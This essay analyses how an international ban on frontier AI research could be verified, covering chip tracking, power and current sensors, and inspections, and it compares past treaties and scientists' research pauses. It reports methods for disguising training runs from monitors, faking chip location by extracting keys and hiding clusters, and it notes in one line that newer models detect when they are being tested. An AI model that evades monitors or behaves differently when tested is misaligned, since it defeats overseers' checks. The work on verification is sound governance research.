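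This is the draft's reason for restricting research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch those three years of erosion to thirty. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because ten researchers rarely make ten times as much progress as one.

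### Ways of checking

Most of the methods that would reveal the least about a laboratory are not ready. The table's readiness judgments draw on prototypes from 2026, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks hardware mechanisms by feasibility.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2026 | What it exposes |
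|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that leave the declared supply chain | Registers and software location checks are feasible soon; tamper-resistant checks need more secure chips | Who owns how many chips, and roughly where |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now | The outside of buildings and their electricity use |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or rewired chips | Usable now, given access | The layout of the site, and possibly secrets inside it |
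| Electrical sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Prototypes and simulations | The rhythm of the work but not its content |
| Hardware that reports its use | Forbidden workloads, or more computing than the owner declared | In research and development | As little as a yes or no, if the design works |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False records of what chips did | In research and development | Code and data, to whoever repeats the work |
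| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, including research | Usable now | Whatever the person knows |

Chip tracking would start at the factory because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors would record each chip at the factory, follow it through packaging, sale and installation, and compare the sellers' records with the owners' declarations. To check later whether a chip has moved, servers around the world can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

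Tracking works much better for future chips than for existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill 62,500 clusters of the largest size the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

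Analysts can recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same chillers as a hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure rests on one test, in which an automated classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Careful concealment might hide larger sites too. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

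Whether satellites are good enough depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that name one. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both choose 10²⁷. With the same chip speed and utilization as before, a hidden cluster would reach the lowest and highest limits in these times:

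| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

Satellites could probably help a great deal in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, since a cluster too small for them to detect would need at least eight years to exceed it. They can't enforce a limit of 10²⁴, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed in a month. But the higher limit allows far more capable systems, and its advantage would not last. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to match those systems in a little over six years.

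At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to check that none left. They could also restrict the cabling, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, connecting 128 chips closely to one another but giving the group only a slow link to everything else. The group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code, so a secretive laboratory might accept this restriction more readily than other checks. New training methods that need less communication between chips would make the restriction less effective.

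### Sensors and records

Several experiments in 2026 used electrical sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, describes recordings from a probe that measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of data, a classifier could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their detector caught at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways. It caught only 48% to 88% of the training disguised in the fourth way, until they added a second test that raised the rate to at least 98%.

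Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to predict how a cheat will disguise training. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, inspectors must first record the permitted work on the operator's own hardware. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

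Neither study shows that the method would work on a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. Kimpson tested a model with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards. False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. A single false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at the rate it implies, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour.

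A power meter for the whole site would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from a site's power use. Chips in such a run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use pulse. The method follows this pulse even when its pace drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%, so a cheat would need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time. The method still needs testing at a real data centre,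 and other equipment with a similar pulse would set off a false alarm.

Inspectors could also use hardware to monitor chips. A meter inside the chip could count its operations, or a secure processor beside it could compare the contents of its memory with the declared job and show inspectors only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip meters and hardware off-switches as research projects.

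Some researchers are looking for ways to check limits without special chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving a chip computing puzzles and timing how long it takes to solve them, to infer how busy it is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enter and leave a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would then have to check the recordings against what the operator had declared.

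One way to do that is to re-run some of the work. The operator keeps a log of every job, along with the code and data needed to re-run it. The verifier picks segments of the log at random, re-runs them on other chips and compares the results. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The verifier must also make sure the log is complete. On a site with 10,000 chips, at the same speed and utilization as before, 10²⁴ operations is about 10% of a month's computing but less than 1% of a year's. To rule out a forbidden run spread over a year, the log would have to cover more than 99% of the chips' work. The re-running must also take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

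For projects hidden from all this equipment, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective tools. The MIRI draft would void secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations, ban retaliation, and offer informants and their families asylum. Scher also suggests rewards, like those from the American financial regulator's program, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblowing only works if enough people know about the project. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and software is easier to hide than a large research team.

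### Objections to the draft

Critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on research. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone own unmonitored. Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors at such clusters could check training code for unfamiliar methods, perhaps with an AI reviewer that reported only violations.

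Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including resident auditors, sting operations and lie detectors. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable. Together, the mechanisms might work fairly well against companies and academics who have to use declared chips. They would do much less against a government with its own secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest case.

Chips are also already widely scattered. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But they argue that a few huge sites hold most of the world's AI computing, so authorities could secure the majority of it quickly. Their timetable covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth and above 100 by the hundredth. Securing the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, although Article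 V gives states only 120 days.

Elsewhere they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right, but it weakens their answer about the scattered chips, because securing 95% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts would still leave about a million unsecured.

The clause on force might start a war, because a member could strike on evidence it considered credible and the council would review the strike only afterwards. MIRI replies that states might attack anyway if they understood the threat, and that the treaty offers them alternatives such as inspections and sanctions. Scher and colleagues add that stating the conditions openly makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. This is a fair point about members, who would have agreed to the conditions, but a non-member would have made no promise not to retaliate and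 might have nuclear weapons. The council also decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

Monitoring on this scale would concentrate power too. Two governments would approve medium-sized training runs anywhere in the coalition, have access to a register of its AI chips and track where some researchers worked. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates and openness as safeguards. Their main reply is that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it if it obeyed anyone. This argument will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, since they would give up some freedom now to avoid a danger they consider remote. Scher's 2026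 paper also warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Waiting for stronger evidence of danger would avoid some of these drawbacks, but it would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, in late 2025. They wanted to stop development before AI systems could automate much of AI research. After that point, inspectors would have to check how people used existing models as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Checking use is harder because running a model takes relatively few chips and inspectors might have to read what users asked it to do.

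### Lighter designs

Governments that won't accept a halt could agree to weaker measures. Scher and colleagues outline a path from joint declarations and secure communication lines between officials, to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and finally to binding limits. They also suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for testing whether models with downloadable weights could help someone make biological weapons.

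Shared testing poses a smaller verification problem, proving that the model tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that would run only code both sides had approved and would hide each side's secrets from the other. They expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. The tests themselves are a bigger weakness, because they can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none. Scher also notes that newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Common standards wouldn't slow development unless governments also agreed on what to do when a model failed.

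Governments could also build the tools for checking limits now and decide on the limits later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that, if the American government takes over AGI development, it include a "designated verification project". This team would develop ways to check a future agreement, including controls built into chips, and would work with other countries on common standards. The work would not require anyone to slow down, so even a government that intended to race could support it. A sensor that revealed only whether a state was complying would reduce the exposure that makes states refuse inspectors. In the meantime, chips would keep spreading and training would keep getting cheaper.

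A later pause would also give inspectors less time to catch cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The stock of computing would keep growing during the pause even if both countries complied, so a secret project would need less and less time to move ahead. If the computing available to such a project doubled every year, an advance that took 32 months at the start of the pause would take one month at the end. Inspectors who could take a year to find the project in 2035 would have only a few weeks by 2040.

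## Earlier treaties and earlier appeals by scientists

Governments have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology without inspectors. Three of the five treaties below that came into force had none. The Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, had more thorough controls than any of the five.

| Treaty or plan | First serious proposal to entry into force | Triggering event | Verification | Who gave up what |
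|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944 to never | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | A UN authority to run all dangerous nuclear work, plus inspections | The United States would have given up its bombs last; the Soviet Union would have given up secrecy first |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 to 1963 (9 years) | Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test, 1954; Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No inspectors; each state used its own sensors | The nuclear powers that joined gave up tests in the air, in space and under water, but kept underground tests |
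| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 to 1970 (12 years) | French and Chinese bomb tests, 1960 and 1964 | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them; five nuclear powers kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 to 1975 (7 years) | American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | None | The United States gave up weapons it had already renounced; the Soviet Union gave up its own on paper only |
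| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 to 1997 (29 years) | Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s; end of the Cold War | Routine and short-notice inspections | The United States and Russia gave up the largest stockpiles; chemical companies let inspectors in |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 to 1989 (6 years) | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | States' own reports on production and trade | Rich countries gave up ozone-destroying gases first; poorer ones got ten more years |

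The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. The chemical weapons treaty took 13 years rather than 29 if the count starts in 1984, when the United States presented a full draft. The Montreal Protocol took 15 years rather than six if the count starts in 1974, when two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone.

Even six years would be long for AI. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about 700-fold in that time. But governments can finish quickly once they want a deal. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the test ban in under two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, so they already knew what their instruments could detect and what the other side would refuse.

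### Why the Baruch Plan failed

People proposed international control of nuclear weapons before any had been built. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. That September, two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

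In early 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a detailed plan for a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. They thought inspections alone would fail. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be far ahead if the plan broke down. The proposal went further than anything governments were seriously discussing for other weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe think people considered it because they had just lived through a terrible war and expected the next one to be nuclear.

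Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, made it harsher by adding swift punishment for violators and removing the veto that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had over atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until late in the process and could withdraw while losing little. A few days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws.

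Each government wanted the other to take the big risk first. In the vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to block it. The two powers' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure had more than one sufficient cause. The two governments distrusted each other, were in conflict around the world, and by mid-1946 were negotiating largely for propaganda, so a fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, any staged AI agreement that began with disclosure would face the same problem of who goes first, because the more secretive state gives up more by disclosing.

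### What the successful treaties had in common

In the treaties that came into force, the strongest parties mostly kept what they valued most. The nuclear powers went on testing underground after 1963, and the NPT let five of them keep their weapons. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons. The big chemical companies could make substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the largest sacrifice, took the longest, and depended on the end of the Cold War. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to agree on than any of these if the leading states believe the technology is what they can least do without.

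Negotiators also tended to ban only what they could check. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check that underground tremors were not bomb tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, and each side could detect other tests from outside its rival's borders. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of deal, in which verification works without exposing anything else. The exception was the biological weapons treaty, which had no verification, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing the weapons.

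The shock of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was not enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted. A crisis may therefore not be enough to produce durable governance of AI, though Chatham House thinks such governance may have to wait for one. When the plan was proposed in 1946, only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes to Boudreaux and colleagues the argument that the NPT later succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

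That route may not be available for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified a level of AI ability beyond which further gains would stop being useful.

Informants have sometimes exposed treaty violations before inspectors did. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors revealed the Soviet biological program and that an exiled opposition group disclosed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected Iran and found violations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The treaty gave other governments a procedure for acting on the group's information. These cases fit Scher's view that whistleblowers would be among the best ways to find a hidden AI project.

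Good verification can also end when relations worsen. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other as before.

### Whether treaties change what states do

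A treaty in force may still achieve nothing. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize a synthesis they published with several colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The team looked for every statistical study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. One member told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

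Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. The worst results were for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which the studies found more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

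Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice associated with better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to produce more effective treaties, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

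That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. States may write penalties only into agreements that they already expect to keep, in which case the penalties would accompany success without causing it. The combined result is also an average, and an average can hide a very successful treaty. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. (The same article wrongly describes the 2022 synthesis as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. That is roughly how many treaties exist.)

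The Montreal Protocol fits the finding about enforcement, since its members agreed to restrict trade in the banned gases with countries outside the treaty. A treaty on AI chips could use the same threat. But the synthesis excludes treaties between two countries, such as the START agreements, so it offers no direct evidence on a deal between only the United States and China.

These effects are hard to measure, even for a treaty as well known as the NPT. Skeptics argue that it mainly attracted states that did not want the bomb anyway, and so did not restrain them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), favors the view that the treaty had some restraining effect. Another CSIS paper, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why nobody can be certain.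 So few states have sought the bomb that reclassifying a handful of events can change the result, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the treaty.

### The physicists' appeals

Scientists' most famous appeal to a government was a request to speed up research. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted with colleagues. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was already interested. They asked the government to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and help pay for experiments. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which began with $6,000 for materials. The letter helped start the American bomb program but was probably not decisive, because the full program began only in late 1941, after British scientists reported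 that a bomb was feasible.

Early in 1939 Szilard had begun by asking the few physicists working on chain reactions to keep their results secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published. From 1940 American physicists withheld their uranium papers, and this time nearly everyone complied. But in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

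In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibility. The petition went through the Army, which delayed it, and Truman probably never saw it. By then the Army had the bomb that the signatories had helped to build, so they could no longer gain leverage by withholding their work.

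The chemist Linus Pauling began collecting signatures against nuclear tests in May 1957. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries. Few of the signers designed weapons, and several leading weapons designers, including Edward Teller, publicly opposed a ban. Even so, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963.

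It is hard to say how much Pauling contributed to this. Fallout from the 1954 test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and parents were reading about radioactive strontium in milk. India's prime minister had proposed a halt to testing three years before the petition. Pauling and his wife Ava Helen probably strengthened an existing public fear, and the petition made it hard for officials to claim that only the uninformed were worried.

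The treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to limit weapons. The United States conducted about twice as many tests after 1963 as before, with nearly all of the later ones underground. Weapons development continued, so whether the petition succeeded depends on which of its aims is meant.

### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten others, including several leaders of the new field, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One put new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacteria, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

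Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* contains the same phrase, so the two accounts may not be independent. Nobody was inspecting laboratories at the time, but historians have not found a notable breach.

The moratorium ended after about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided that the work could resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. The guidelines also specified weakened bacteria. For some of these, only one cell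 in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the work, it could punish a breach by withholding money.

Compliance weakened as the prospect of profit grew. Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach but kept working with the results for weeks before eventually destroying the clones.

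Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, since the guidelines mainly concerned natural DNA. The restrictions changed Genentech's method and may even have led it to a better one. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was small. Berg thinks the pause earned scientists the public's trust and so helped the field flourish.

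The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments, came into force a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marks the anniversary of both. The Soviet weapons program violated the treaty, while Asilomar's voluntary rules were better observed, at least among scientists who needed the NIH's money.

The next such pause came nearly four decades later, on 20 January 2012, when 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. They included the leaders of two teams that had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Grady (2012), in *Scientists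 to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, reported that suspensions of biomedical research were "almost unheard of" and that the United States had seen only one before.

They extended the halt after the World Health Organization asked for more time, and it lasted a year. In October 2012 three of the leading researchers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had reached a decision. The full group declared the pause over in January 2013. According to Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, laboratories in the United States and US-funded laboratories elsewhere still had to wait for their funder's rules. The US government issued these a month later.

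The pause delayed the experiments it covered by about a year, while other work on bird flu continued. In March 2012 the American advisory board that had first wanted to remove sensitive details from the two disputed studies reversed its position. The journals published both studies, including the findings that had caused the alarm, before the pause ended.

The American government later imposed a stronger halt. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group then asked for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks. Researchers in the field, including the leaders of the two ferret studies, responded with a statement calling the work safe and essential. That October the White House stopped funding experiments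 expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, with an exception for urgent needs. New rules replaced the funding pause in December 2017.

In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) treats the funding pause as a response to the accidents. The appeal may have influenced the pause's form, but the accidents would probably have forced some action even without the appeal. Epstein also notes that the rules since then, including the 2024 policy, have applied only to government-funded research.

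### Gene editing and the researcher who went ahead

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. In March 2015 a group of scientists writing in *Nature* asked colleagues not to edit human embryos, even for research. A week later another group, including Berg, argued in *Science* that no one should yet try such editing in patients. *Trust in Science* compares these events to those of the 1970s, because both times private discussions among colleagues led to a published letter and then to a conference. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead without evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

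He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead with editing human embryos, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from them. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own funds and evaded oversight, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In March 2019 Berg joined 17 others in calling for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos, initially for perhaps five years. Governments did not adopt one, though many countries already had national bans. In 2004 he had doubted that the Asilomar approach could settle disputes over inherited gene therapy. He thought it had worked in 1975 because scientists raised the alarm themselves and acted before an organized opposition formed. Later disputes, in his view, involved money and deep religious and ethical differences.

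The question is still open. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, June 2026) covers experiments with a newer technique that may make engineered embryos practical. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two American authors, writing in a medical journal, asked for credible international oversight.

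Objections can still influence policy in individual countries. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates had asked for wider consultation.

### An explanation that fits some of the cases

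One plausible explanation is that appeals stop work when the signatories do the work themselves, few laboratories are involved, funders can enforce the pause, and little is lost by stopping. The Einstein letter is not a test of this explanation because Einstein wanted work to begin. It does show how much easier it is to arrange for work to start than to stop, since one willing government was enough to start it.

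| Appeal | Signatories do the work | Few laboratories | Funder can enforce | Low cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's request for secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No, since publishing first brings credit | One team published |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it wanted the bomb | No | The United States used the bomb |
| Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | No | A three-year halt, then a partial ban |
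| Berg letter, 1974 | Yes | Fairly few | Mostly | Fairly low | Work stopped until Asilomar |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Fairly low | Work stopped for a year |
| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Low for the government | Funding stopped for three years |
| Gene-editing appeals, 2015 | Some | No | In part | Low for most | Most complied; one researcher did not |
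| Call for a moratorium, 2019 | Some | No | In part | Low for most | No global moratorium |

The explanation fits the Berg letter and the 2012 pause, which more or less met all four conditions, and it also predicts the failures of 1939 and 1945. The insulin race is better evidence than any comparison between rows of the table that compliance depends on how much scientists must give up. The field and the rules stayed the same, but compliance worsened as the rewards for going faster grew. Berg would dispute describing the sacrifice to scientists' own interests as "low", since he remembers it as considerable.

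Pauling's petition is the clearest exception. Outsiders signed it, and governments believed they had a lot to lose, yet testing stopped for almost three years. Outsiders also asked for the 2014 pause, over the objections of the researchers doing the work. In both cases, a government that paid for the work decided to stop it. In 1945 the government wanted the work to continue, and it made no difference that insiders had signed the petition. So whether the funder wants the work to continue may matter more than who signs. Frontier AI companies largely pay for their own research, as Genentech did, and have no equivalent of the NIH.

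He Jiankui's experiment shows that an appeal can persuade almost everyone and still fail if one person acting alone can do the harm, although for some technologies it is enough that most people stop. The explanation needs a fifth condition for these cases, that nobody can carry on alone, but adding conditions until every case fits makes it less convincing. Four yes-or-no conditions already allow 16 combinations, and eight cases are too few to tell which condition matters. The two clearest successes are also both in biology, where many researchers depended on the same public funder.

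The choice of famous cases also biases the table. Grady knew of only two voluntary biomedical pauses, and both are included, while most appeals that journals printed and everyone ignored are missing. The true success rate is therefore probably much lower than the table suggests. Some of the missing appeals may have met all four conditions and still failed, which would make the conditions less reliable than they look. The table also omits quiet agreements not to run an experiment, which would raise the success rate. The treaty table has the same bias, since five of its six entries came into force. A wider selection would include the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

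## What governments have signed and refused since 2023

Governments have signed or adopted many documents on AI since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Of the main ones, only the Council of Europe convention creates a legal duty, and none limits how capable an AI system may become. They show how far each government was willing to go when it had little to lose by agreeing.

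| Document | Who backed it | Who held out | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Nobody who attended | To study the risks of frontier AI and meet again |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Nobody | To stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Most large Chinese developers | To set risk limits and stop work on a model that would exceed them |
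| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | To work out when a model's risks become severe |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Nobody | To help poorer countries develop and use AI |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members, without a final vote | Russia and six others wanted a sovereignty clause | To create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
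| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | To make AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy |
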